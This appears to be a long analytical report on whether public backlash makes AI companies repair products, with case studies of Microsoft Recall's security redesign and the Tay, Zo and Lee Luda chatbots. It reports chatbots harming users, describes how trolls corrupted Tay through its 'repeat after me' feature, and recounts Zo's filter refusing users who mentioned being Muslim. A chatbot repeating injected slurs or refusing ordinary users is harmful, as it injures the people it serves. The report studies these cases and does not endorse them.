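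Some companies have changed the product itself. Epic makes software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in several hundred American hospitals. After outside investigators found flaws in it, Epic released a second version with different inputs and a different definition of what it was predicting. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. The new version works differently, whatever it did for Epic's image, but only a separate test can show whether it predicts better.

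### Do the totals support the view?

The totals from Xiao and colleagues describe what follows AI incidents in general, so they don't isolate what backlash adds. The model found public outcry in only 95 of the 1,060 incidents. Their definition of outcry included protests, petitions and anger on social media but not critical news coverage by itself, so it leaves out some of what this report counts as backlash.

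The published numbers also don't show how many of the 95 incidents with outcry were among the 112 with a design change. If all 95 were, the rate of design changes was 100% for incidents with outcry and less than 2% (17 of 965) for the rest. If none were, the rates were 0% and 11.6%. Both extremes are implausible, but the published numbers are consistent with either one and with everything in between.

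Press reports also miss repairs that companies make without announcing them, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Missing these repairs lowers the count, while counting promises that companies never kept raises it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

The timing of news coverage probably also matters, and may explain some of the apparent preference for words over repairs. A company can issue a statement on the day of the scandal, but repairs take longer, roughly two to six months for the face-analysis companies. Popchanovska and colleagues used the first article linked to each incident, and an article from the first week cannot report a repair made in the sixth month.

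All three studies lean towards well-documented cases. Famous companies face more pressure than obscure ones, so the collections will exaggerate how common repairs are across the industry if pressure works, or how common public relations responses are if it mainly produces those. Johnson and colleagues chose their 40 campaigns partly for how much public information existed about them, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They also suspect that some owners had reasons they never made public, such as pressure from shareholders or disappointing financial projections.

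### The comparison that is missing

A fair test would compare incidents that were about equally serious but drew very different amounts of anger. Seriousness has to be matched because worse failures draw more anger and also give a company more reason to make repairs. If backlash changes only the presentation, the incidents with more anger should produce more apologies and new policies but no more design changes, and a year later the products involved should be no safer than those that drew less anger. Timing might provide suitable comparisons. If two similar failures came to light in the same year, one in a quiet week and the other during an election, the difference in attention would have little to do with how dangerous they were.

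The study by Johnson and colleagues comes closest to such a comparison. They report that owners were more likely to act on harms when criticism had gone viral, which counts against the strict version of the view. But they give no figures for this and did not match the cases for seriousness.

Researchers could do part of the work with existing data. The AIAAIC repository is public, so they could recode it and cross-tabulate outcry with design changes, which Xiao and colleagues did not report doing. The result would be rough, because at the average rate the 95 incidents with outcry would include about ten design changes, and chance alone could easily move that number by six in either direction. Popchanovska and colleagues have released their code and data, but none of their 32 types records public anger, and the data include only one article per incident, so researchers could not use them to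 measure how much coverage each incident received. Johnson and colleagues have published their annotated cases, including the 16 systems still in use, which would help researchers study a few campaigns more closely.

These sources all record what people reported about a product. To learn whether the product became safer, someone would have to test it before and after the criticism, and by the time a scandal breaks it is often too late to run the first test. Raji and Buolamwini could compare their results with 2017 figures only because the audit that started the criticism had measured error rates.

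## The view that backlash repairs only what outsiders can see

After the face-analysis audits, Microsoft and Amazon nearly closed the gender gap in accuracy that the auditors had publicised, but not the age gap, which the earlier audits had not measured. People who hold the third view expect this pattern wherever the public puts pressure on a company. They agree that backlash changes products, because it costs companies money. But they think only visible harms bring that cost, so companies work on those.

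Hidden harms might then stay the same, and the public would still gain from the visible repairs. But if the company moved staff from hidden problems to visible ones, the hidden problems would get worse, and backlash could do more harm than good.

### Paying for one task among several

The reasoning comes from the economics of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when it can measure only part of a worker's job. Their first example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought that teachers would work harder. Opponents thought that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. A bonus affects both how hard people work and which tasks they work on. If the employer cannot measure one task at all, and time spent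 on one task leaves less for the other, the best contract may be a flat salary.

This result assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it. If one task then earns a bonus, they put all of that work into it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why home remodelling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A homeowner cannot easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder rushing to meet a deadline would neglect both. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward finishing on time, because the work is more standardised and the buyer can check its quality.

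For a worker who doesn't mind risk and does some of both tasks, the best bonus for the measured task is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task increases the burden of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the burden of extra work on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, possibly even negative. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger.

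In the case of backlash, the public takes the employer's place. The bonus is the loss a company avoids by not making people angry, and reducing visible harm is the measured task. The comparison isn't exact, because an employer can lower a bonus that distorts the work, but nobody sets the level of public anger. A company could still use another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's results, that an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in a different job. One team could handle complaints while another, with its own budget, looked for harm that nobody had complained about.

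### A worked illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a product causes visible harm of 100/(1 + v) and hidden harm of 100/(1 + h), where v and h are the numbers of engineering teams the company assigns to reducing each. With no teams, each harm is 100. The first team halves it, and each further team reduces it by less. Because of backlash, the company bears 90% of the visible harm, through lost customers and contracts, but only 10% of the hidden harm.

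With eight teams, the company will assign v teams to visible harm and h to hidden harm so as to minimize its own cost, 90/(1 + v) + 10/(1 + h). The cost is lowest when a little more effort would reduce it equally on either side, which happens when 90/(1 + v)² equals 10/(1 + h)². Then 1 + v is three times as large as 1 + h, so 6.5 teams work on visible harm and 1.5 on hidden harm.

| Effort | On visible harm | On hidden harm | Visible harm | Hidden harm | Total harm |
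|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units, split evenly | 2 | 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 8 units, split evenly | 4 | 4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| 8 units, split to suit the company | 6.5 | 1.5 | 13.3 | 40.0 | 53.3 |

If the company had four evenly divided teams before the criticism and hired four more in response, total harm falls from 66.7 to 53.3. If it already had eight evenly divided teams and only reassigned them, total harm rises from 40 to 53.3. In this example, backlash reduces harm if it enlarges the safety effort and increases harm if it only redirects that effort.

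Even when the company doubles its effort from four teams to eight, hidden harm rises from 33.3 to 40, so the people who suffer it are worse off although total harm falls. The company would need more than six teams to reduce total harm, and ten to return hidden harm to its original level.

But assuming an even split at the start is generous to the company. If its four teams had already focused more on visible harm, in the way that suited the company, total harm would have been 88.9 and hidden harm 66.7, and doubling the effort would have reduced both. In this model, backlash does damage only if the company was paying reasonable attention to hidden harm beforehand.

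### Crash tests and nursing homes

Car makers have faced a version of this choice. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund, publishes crash ratings. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour. Manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of them then earned a good rating.

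The institute later crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating there, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Three would have rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The crash pushed the RAV4's structure in up to 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and its door opened. Two of the SUVs looked the same on both sides with their bumper covers off but still gave way much further on the passenger's side, so inspection would not have caught every case.

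These results suggest that manufacturers neglected the passenger's side more than they diverted effort from it. IIHS gave no figures for the passenger's side of earlier versions, so that side may not have gotten worse, and three of the seven SUVs held up about equally well on both sides. IIHS had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver.

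The IIHS then began to rate the passenger's side too. Of the first 13 midsize cars it tested, ten earned a good rating and none had a poor or marginal structure, according to *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles*. These were newer cars of a different class, so the new rating may not explain all of the improvement.

Nursing homes provide some evidence that publicity diverts effort. In 2002 the American government began publishing quality scores for them. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on others. Customers had started to respond to the scores, and there was no sign that homes had cut the resources they spent on quality, so they had probably moved effort from unpublished measures to published ones. But researchers who followed 13,683 nursing facilities through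 the same programme found that unreported care also improved overall. The programme therefore doesn't show whether publicity usually diverts effort.

### Harm that nobody can make a company pay for

The broadest evidence about AI comes from what companies tell their investors. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Those risks should include harm to other people if it ends up costing the company money, but need not otherwise. Allmendinger and colleagues used these disclosures to examine which harms to others become financial risks for companies.

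The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in at least one of them. A language model sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities, and sorted the filings' warnings of harm from AI into the same types. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check both the filings in force when the incident began and the next regular one. An incident counted as disclosed if the company named its type of risk in the later filing or reported the incident itself. A general warning could be enough, such as Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed".

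Companies disclosed the risk type of half the incidents overall. They disclosed it for 67% of system failures, which include false answers, breakdowns and security attacks, but for 2% (four of 169) of what the researchers call social system harms. These harms are disinformation and surveillance, damage to the public's sources of information, and the concentration of power.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, from before and after the incidents covered the type of risk in the chatbot incident but not the type in the search incident.

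Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is that nobody in particular can make a company pay for a social system harm. Someone who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or stop using the service, and European data protection law gives them a right to claim compensation. Disinformation harms the public at large, so few individuals have a claim. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

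Fraud is a useful test of this explanation because its victims are identifiable but usually cannot recover their money from the platform. If someone loses savings to a deepfake advertisement on Facebook, American law largely shields the platform from liability because someone else posted it. Companies failed to disclose the risk type of 42% of fraud incidents, more than for most system failures. This suggests that having identifiable victims is not enough, and that those victims must also be able to penalize the company.

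The finding also complicates the third view. Every incident in the study had reached a public database, usually through the press, so none was completely hidden. Journalists noticed what happened to the Turkish sites and traced it to Google, but no one could turn that knowledge into a loss for Alphabet. Some harm is therefore public and still puts no pressure on the company.

The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers sorted the risks. When they used seven broad categories, 58% of social system harms went undisclosed, rather than 98%, compared with 33% of system failures. The gap between the two remains under the broad categories but is much smaller. The researchers prefer the finer sorting because the broad one would count a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers as a warning about damage to the public's sources of information.

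A more serious limitation is that filings record warnings, not repairs. Allmendinger and colleagues could not observe costs, so they cannot tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or had a cost it kept quiet about. They also could not see how many engineers worked on each problem. Companies seem to write these warnings more in response to the general mood about AI than to their own incidents. Of the 972 times a company first disclosed a type of AI risk, 94% fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. The study is therefore good evidence of which harms companies treat as financial risks, but weak evidence of where they put their safety effort.

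Backlash also misses harm that nobody reported. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone identifying the pattern.

Slow harms are also hard to record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report. The person affected may not object. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2025, many users who had become attached to it demanded it back.

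Sometimes only the company can count the harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only a handful of the 2025 total came from individual cases and safety tests, and nearly all of it came from three broader reports, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about its own users.

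### Do repairs spill over?

Critics of the third view reply that visible and hidden harms often have the same causes, and that the same staff and tools often address both. A company that collects better training data to stop one embarrassing error may correct others that came from the same gap. Engineers hired after a scandal may stay for years, and a test they build for one complaint can find problems nobody had complained about. This is the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula where C₁₂ is negative, which makes strong pressure on the measured task more worthwhile.

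The worked illustration changes a lot if each unit of effort on visible harm also counts as half a unit of effort on hidden harm. With this spillover, the company puts all eight teams on visible harm, and total harm is 31.1, compared with 34.3 for an even split and 30.7 for the best possible split. Pressure on visible harm alone would then reduce total harm nearly as much as balanced pressure could.

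How much a fix also helps with problems outsiders can't see probably depends on what the company changes. A filter that blocks one kind of answer is unlikely to help with anything else, while retraining a model or redesigning how a product stores data might. A company in a hurry has reason to choose the filter.

Evidence from outside AI is mixed. In the mining study, injuries may have fallen as a side effect of work on citations. In medicine, *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* describes some evidence that British doctors' care for unrewarded conditions got worse when a scheme paid them to improve care for other conditions. It also describes a British hospital scheme that reduced deaths at first but later lost this effect, possibly because care for unrewarded conditions had improved as well. If so, the scheme looked like a failure because its benefits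 had spread to the comparison group, erasing the difference that researchers measure.

To show spillover in an AI product, testers would have to measure a harm that nobody had complained about, before and after the repair, in both that product and a similar one that had not been criticised. If repairs spill over, the harm should fall faster in the criticised product. If the company diverted effort from that harm to the repair, the harm should fall more slowly there or rise. The comparison works only if the second company did not react to its rival's scandal, which is hard to guarantee.

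Testers can sometimes start after the scandal, because some developers keep older versions of a model available to business customers for a time. Outsiders can run the same test on the old and new versions while both are on sale. News reports are a poor substitute for these tests because, as Popchanovska and colleagues point out, the press is more likely to learn of lawsuits, official orders and public statements than of other responses.

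Companies could also publish how many people worked on each kind of safety problem before and after a scandal. Those figures would show whether the company had added safety staff or only reassigned them, though not whether the product had become safer.

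## How Microsoft rebuilt Recall, and what the rebuilding left open

Outsiders examined Recall before and after Microsoft rebuilt it under criticism, as they had with the face-analysis services. Recall takes a screenshot of a Windows 11 PC every few seconds, reads the text in it, and lets the owner search the screenshots in ordinary language. Someone who types "sofa" can find the shop page they were looking at last month. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip fast enough to do this AI work without sending anything over the internet.

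### What the first version stored

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 and planned to release it on 18 June. Before the planned release, *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, described how Recall behaved on a PC without the special chip. Recall saved the text from every screenshot as plain text in one database file in the user's own folder. The file recorded nearly everything the user had seen, sorted by application, and even when they minimised a window. Deleted messages stayed in it, including those a messaging app had deleted automatically. Several days of work took up about 90 kilobytes, so a thief could copy months of records in seconds.

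According to a Microsoft FAQ that Beaumont quoted on social media, Recall would also "not hide information such as passwords or financial account numbers".

Microsoft had stressed that the data stayed on the PC and that Windows encrypted it. Beaumont replied that encryption helps if somebody steals the laptop, but that Windows decrypts files for any program the logged-in user runs, including malware. To test this, he ran an ordinary infostealer, a program criminals use to copy saved passwords. Microsoft's security software detected it but took more than ten minutes to act, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

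Beaumont withheld the technical details to give Microsoft time to respond. In early June another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published TotalRecall, a tool that extracted the database, so that others could check the problem. The Windows news site Thurrott has since objected, in *Microsoft Denies a New Recall Security Vulnerability Claim*, that Hagenah had taken a pre-release version and removed its protections. That is a fair reason for caution, but after the tool's release Microsoft announced that it had encrypted the search database and would decrypt screenshots only after a login. It would have had little need to make these changes if the version it was about to ship already worked that way.

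### From the announcement to the release

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *1st June 2024*, relayed Beaumont's findings and pointed out that malicious software could now target a single file. Six days later Microsoft announced three changes in its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024). Recall would be off unless the owner turned it on. Owners would have to register with Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, and use it each time they viewed their history. Windows would decrypt the screenshots only when the owner logged in this way.

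Microsoft still meant to release Recall on 18 June. On 13 June it postponed the release and said Recall would go first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who test unfinished versions of Windows. Neither this announcement nor the one on 7 June mentioned the isolated area of memory on which the later design depends. The postponement probably did more for security than the first fixes, because it gave engineers time to rebuild the product. Microsoft described the new architecture on 27 September, and Insiders were testing it by December. The general release came in April 2025, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*, about ten months later than planned.

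Public criticism was not the only pressure on Microsoft. Two days after the company announced Recall, Fortune's David Meyer (2024) reported in *Privacy regulators quiz Microsoft over Windows’ incoming Recall AI feature* that regulators were asking questions. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much those questions influenced the company. Microsoft had also declared on 3 May that security was its top priority, but that pledge was evidently not enough by itself, since it announced Recall 17 days later. In June it said it had heard "a clear signal" from customers, and its changes addressed several of Beaumont's main complaints.

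Beaumont had also complained about Microsoft's wording. The company called Recall optional when it was on by default, and called its screenshots "snapshots". Microsoft has since made Recall properly optional and rebuilt the software, but it still calls the screenshots "snapshots". If backlash changed only the presentation, one would expect Microsoft to have changed the wording and left the software as it was.

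### The new design

Microsoft described the rebuilt version in its *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). Recall is off unless the owner turns it on during PC setup, and the owner can remove it from Windows. To use it, they have to register a face or fingerprint.

Recall encrypts each screenshot with a separate key, and the PC's Trusted Platform Module, a security component that holds secrets, protects those keys. Recall processes and searches the screenshots inside an enclave, an area of memory that a layer of software beneath Windows seals off so that no other program on the machine can read it, even one run by an administrator. When the owner opens Recall, Windows Hello checks their identity. The enclave then decrypts only what they ask for, and the permission expires after a time. A filter, on by default, is meant to skip screens that show passwords, card numbers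 or national ID numbers.

Microsoft's security team spent months trying to break the design, and the company hired an outside firm to do the same. Microsoft's announcement left out the firm's name and both sets of findings, so the useful evidence comes from people Microsoft did not hire.

Making Recall opt-in was the simplest change, and it may protect the most people, because anyone who never turns Recall on has no database to steal, however good the encryption is. There seems to be no public figure for how many people have turned it on.

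### Other accounts and stolen laptops

In 2024 Beaumont showed that someone with another account on the same PC could read the owner's database. In the rebuilt version the encryption keys are tied to the owner's Windows Hello identity, so another user should not be able to decrypt the files. The tests so far support this. For Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*, a reporter tried in December 2024 to open the database and the screenshot files, and could not open either. Researchers had read the database with a common database program that spring.

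The reporter said he could not immediately tell how good the encryption was. Hagenah, who broke the original Recall, looked for faults in it again in 2026 and called the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*. Because he broke the original, his praise is better evidence than Microsoft's own tests.

Stolen laptops were a smaller problem from the start. Even Beaumont accepted that the original encryption helped if a laptop was stolen. The new design adds a separate check inside Recall, but it accepts a PIN in place of a face or fingerprint. A short PIN is safe only if Windows limits how often a thief can guess.

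In November 2026, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hello Again* that this limit can fail. With physical access to an AMD laptop, they could find any four-digit Windows Hello PIN within 40 hours, instead of the 69 days the limit should have imposed. They told Microsoft and the chip makers. None of the companies has committed to fixing the underlying flaws, but Microsoft now recommends PINs of at least six digits. At the researchers' speed, trying every six-digit PIN would take about 168 days. They did not test Recall, but a thief who worked out the PIN could probably open it, because the same PIN unlocks both the laptop and Recall.

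### Malicious software

Until the owner unlocks Recall, the redesign protects well against the attack that Beaumont tried, because an infostealer that copies the stored files now gets encrypted data. But without any login, Hagenah's new tool could still obtain the most recent screenshots and some information about the database. It could also delete the whole history, which investigators might want as evidence after a break-in.

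The protection is much weaker once the owner logs in. To display a screenshot, the enclave has to pass a decrypted copy to the timeline program, which runs outside the enclave. Windows Hello controls when data may leave the enclave, but Windows does not isolate the timeline program from other software running under the same account or check that only Microsoft's code runs inside it. Hagenah showed that malicious software with no special privileges can wait for the owner to log in and then collect the decrypted screenshots and text. Windows Central reported that this access can continue long after the owner has stopped using Recall.

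In 2024 David Weston, Microsoft's head of Windows security, told Windows Central that "anything sensitive is always encrypted". PC Gamer's *Cybersecurity experts raise the alarm over Windows Recall again* quotes Hagenah as saying "The vault is real, but the trust boundary ends too early." The stored files are encrypted, but a screenshot on its way to the display is not.

Microsoft had addressed this kind of attack in its September 2024 description, writing that the time limit on each login "restricts attempts by latent malware trying to 'ride along' with a user authentication". Hagenah used almost the same words for his tool, which he said "silently rides along" when the user logs in. But Microsoft also stated in the 2024 description that the timeline program sits outside the enclave and that the design treats it as untrusted. A careful reader could have found the gap then, but Microsoft's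 summary of the design would have given most customers the impression that there was none.

Hagenah sent Microsoft his findings and source code on 6 March 2026. Microsoft opened a case nine days later and closed it on 3 April, ruling that the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". A spokesman later said that the tool did not bypass a security boundary and that the time limit reduces the effect of malicious queries.

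There is a good case for the ruling. Windows generally treats a program as acting for the person who runs it, so malicious software running under the owner's account can already read their documents and copy their saved passwords. If the ability to read a user's own data counted as a vulnerability, most of Windows would be vulnerable. Any program that displays a screenshot also has to hold a readable copy of it. Thurrott adds that Recall works as Microsoft described it, that nobody has to turn it on, and that it sends none of this information outside the PC.

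Beaumont had answered part of this argument in 2024. An infostealer already takes saved passwords, he wrote, but Recall would let it take everything the victim had ever looked at. After the redesign, a thief could still take that history but had to wait until the owner next opened Recall. The wait could be less than a day if the owner searches their history every morning, though it may be long if they turned Recall on and forgot about it.

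The ruling may be right by Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, but Microsoft could probably have narrowed the gap without giving up the feature. It runs the service that fetches data from the enclave as a "protected process", using the same technology that shields antivirus software from tampering. Its stated reasons for the ruling don't explain why the timeline program has no similar protection.

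It is unclear whether criminals have used any of this. GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026) reports that malicious hackers have already written code to take Recall's screenshots, but it doesn't name any victims or malware. It refers readers to a technical overview by Beaumont, whose 2024 findings came from experiments on his own data.

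### Someone who knows the PIN

Anyone who knows the owner's PIN can read Recall without malicious software. Beaumont wrote in 2024 that privacy specialists were extremely worried about households with domestic abuse, where the person reading the history may live with the person it records.

The login check now stops someone from opening Recall on an unlocked PC while the owner is out of the room, but it does not stop a partner who has watched the owner type their PIN. Tom's Hardware found that Recall required a face or fingerprint during setup but then accepted a four-digit PIN. Microsoft says it allows the PIN so that people do not lose their data if a camera or fingerprint reader breaks. The Tom's Hardware reporter could also open the timeline from another computer, using the remote access program TeamViewer.

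A partner with the PIN might also be able to turn Recall on. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, changing Recall's settings requires Windows Hello credentials, which can include a PIN. An icon near the clock shows when Recall is saving screenshots, so an owner who knows what it means might notice that Recall is on.

### What the filter misses

The filter is the easiest part of the redesign to test, since anyone with a suitable PC can type in a fake card number and see whether Recall saves it. Tom's Hardware did this in December 2024.

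| What the reporter put on the screen | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|
| A card number, username and password in Notepad | Yes |
| A loan application in PDF form, with name, birth date and Social Security number | Yes |
| A home-made web form asking for a credit card number | Yes |
| The payment pages of two online shops | No card details |

The reporter got the same results with a real card number. He had designed the examples to test the filter, but people do keep passwords in text files and fill in loan forms on their computers. Microsoft replied that it would keep improving the filter and asked users to report what it missed.

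The filter does seem to have improved. The same reporter, Avram Piltch, tested it again for The Register in August 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers*. The filter kept out financial data, some passwords and most Social Security numbers, but Recall still saved others. The two trials were not a controlled comparison, so they can't show how much the filter improved.

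Some misses are probably unavoidable. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) tested how well a range of AI models, not including Recall's filter, could tell whether a screenshot contained private content. The models averaged 89.0% on screenshots from Android phones but only 63.3% on those from PCs. They did far worse at picking out the private item, though a filter that skips the whole screenshot doesn't need to do that.

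If the filter misses a card number, the mistake does less harm than it would have in 2024, because Recall now saves the number in an encrypted store instead of a plain-text file. But the filter would matter most when the other protections fail, as they do when malicious software reads the history after a login.

### People who never agreed to be recorded

Recall asks a PC's owner for permission, but not the people who send the owner messages. Someone who sends a disappearing message cannot know whether the recipient's PC has saved a screenshot of it.

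Other companies have dealt with part of this problem. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on the app's blog, explains that Microsoft had given developers no setting to keep their apps out of Recall, so Signal used a feature that film companies rely on to prevent copying. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal blocks Microsoft Recall from recalling* compares the effect to taking a screenshot of Netflix, which often comes out blank. The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks in July.

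Signal's method also blocks screenshots that people want, and it can interfere with screen readers. Users can turn the block off after a warning, but the setting applies only to that computer, so a Signal user depends on their correspondents leaving it on. Jlund pointed out that Microsoft already kept private browsing windows out of Recall by default and argued that private messages deserve at least the same care.

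Beaumont had raised both problems in the same post, so a lack of publicity doesn't explain why Microsoft fixed the open database thoroughly but did less to protect other people's messages. The reason may be that Microsoft could encrypt the database and leave Recall just as useful to its owner, whereas protecting those messages would mean recording less, and recording everything is the point of the feature. If so, the rebuilding removed the original cause of one harm, a history that was easy to steal, but not the harm that comes from keeping the history at all.

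### Recall since its release

The protections have lasted. In April 2026, a year after the general release, GeekWire still described Recall as an opt-in feature. Some customers rejected it anyway. In April 2025, the University of Pennsylvania's security office warned that the version available then posed "substantial and unacceptable" challenges and urged the university's administrators to disable it. GeekWire also estimated that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, so its remaining weaknesses affect a small share of users at most.

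Recall's own future is less certain. Windows Central reported in January 2026 that Microsoft was rethinking the feature. According to Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, sources said at the time that Recall had not delivered the experience Microsoft intended and that Microsoft might develop the idea further under another name.

In October 2026, the website Windows Latest found a possible successor to Recall, an unlisted Microsoft app called Context Vault (internally Project Pantheon). Users add web pages, files, text, audio or video by hand and then ask an AI model questions about the collection. The app takes no automatic screenshots. According to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*, people would have to install it from the Microsoft Store, and early reactions were still rather negative.

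Saving items by hand would deal with the harm that the rebuilt Recall left in place, because a friend's message or a password would enter the collection only if the user put it there. But Context Vault could bring new risks. The test version can use AI models in the cloud, whereas Microsoft had defended Recall by saying that everything stayed on the PC. It can also let other companies' AI tools read the collection. And it needs no special chip, so far more PCs could run it.

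Huculak reports that Microsoft has considered encryption, Windows Hello and separate permissions for each app, but has not confirmed any of them for a public version. Microsoft also has not confirmed that the app is related to its plans for Recall. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) gives no launch date.

The idea of an automatic record has also spread beyond Microsoft. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* reports that OpenAI now offers Mac users Computer History, which lets ChatGPT remember what they do on their computers. This suggests that two years of criticism of Microsoft did not deter a competitor from offering a similar feature. It is not evidence of displacement, because nobody has shown that people chose Computer History after avoiding Recall.

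Microsoft apparently plans to make Recall more widely available after some changes, according to *Windows 11* (2026), a report that the German financial site FinanzNachrichten carried in November 2026. If that happens, the unprotected timeline program will matter to many more people than it does now.

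## What companies changed in chatbots they withdrew or restricted

Microsoft made Recall's history much harder to steal by encrypting it. A chatbot that insults people or invents facts is harder to repair, because its replies come from a model trained on a vast amount of text, and nobody can identify which part of the model produced a particular sentence. Companies under criticism have therefore often left the model as it was and blocked certain words, shortened conversations, added a warning or switched the product off. These changes may make a failure rarer or harder to trigger, but the same failure can return in a later product.

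### Tay and Zo

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter in March 2016. An organised group flooded it with racist slogans, Tay repeated them in its own tweets, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. According to Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one*, this was possible because Tay learned immediately from what users wrote and had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a tweet. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one.

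One way to remove the cause is to have a person review what a bot learns from users. On Pandorabots, a platform for building chatbots, bots can remember details within one conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything they would use with other people. The company's chief executive told Quartz in 2018 that trolls had organised several attempts to corrupt its best-known bot, Mitsuku, and had failed.

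Microsoft's most visible change was a topic filter. Nine months after withdrawing Tay, it released a successor, Zo. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported at the launch that Zo refused to discuss American politicians, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. The filter did not block everything, and in 2017 BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent", according to Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits*. Microsoft said it had corrected the error.

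The closest thing to an independent re-test came from a Quartz writer who talked with Zo occasionally for more than a year. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she added that it was for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in chatting about religion. It dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah but replied cheerfully to one about going to church on Sunday. Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo's replies to a few of the blocked words softened, but its replies to the others stayed the same.

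Zo's filter probably prevented another Tay, since no similar takeover seems to have happened before Microsoft closed Zo in 2019. But it worked by refusing to talk to some of the people whom Tay's slogans had insulted. These refusals were less likely to attract public attention than a screenshot of a chatbot praising Nazis, because a teenager whom Zo refused to talk to would probably just have closed the app. It is unclear whether Microsoft removed Tay's way of learning, because a spokesperson told Quartz that Zo still learned from its conversations, alongside fixed rules and human intervention.

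### Lee Luda

In December 2020 Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Within three weeks users were sharing its abusive remarks about lesbians, disabled people and other groups, and people who had used the company's other apps discovered that Scatter Lab had built Luda from their private messages. The company suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

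Both problems had much the same source. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the findings of the country's privacy regulator. Scatter Lab trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of two of its apps, one of them called Science of Love. Both apps analysed people's relationships from their chat logs. Luda answered by picking from a store of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had sent, so it could repeat a real person's prejudice as its own opinion or reveal someone's private details.

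Scatter Lab had tested Luda on about 2,000 people for six months and banned the offensive words that came up. In an interview in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021), its chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, admitted that this was not enough, because 820,000 people went on to use the bot and found other ways to provoke it.

Three days after the suspension, with the regulator already investigating, Scatter Lab said it would discard the database and the trained model. It maintained that the data contained nothing that could identify anyone, according to Koo in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. In April the regulator concluded that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages, and fined it 103.3 million won (about $93,000). Because the investigation followed press reports, it is hard to tell how much of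 the later repair was due to the criticism and how much to the regulator.

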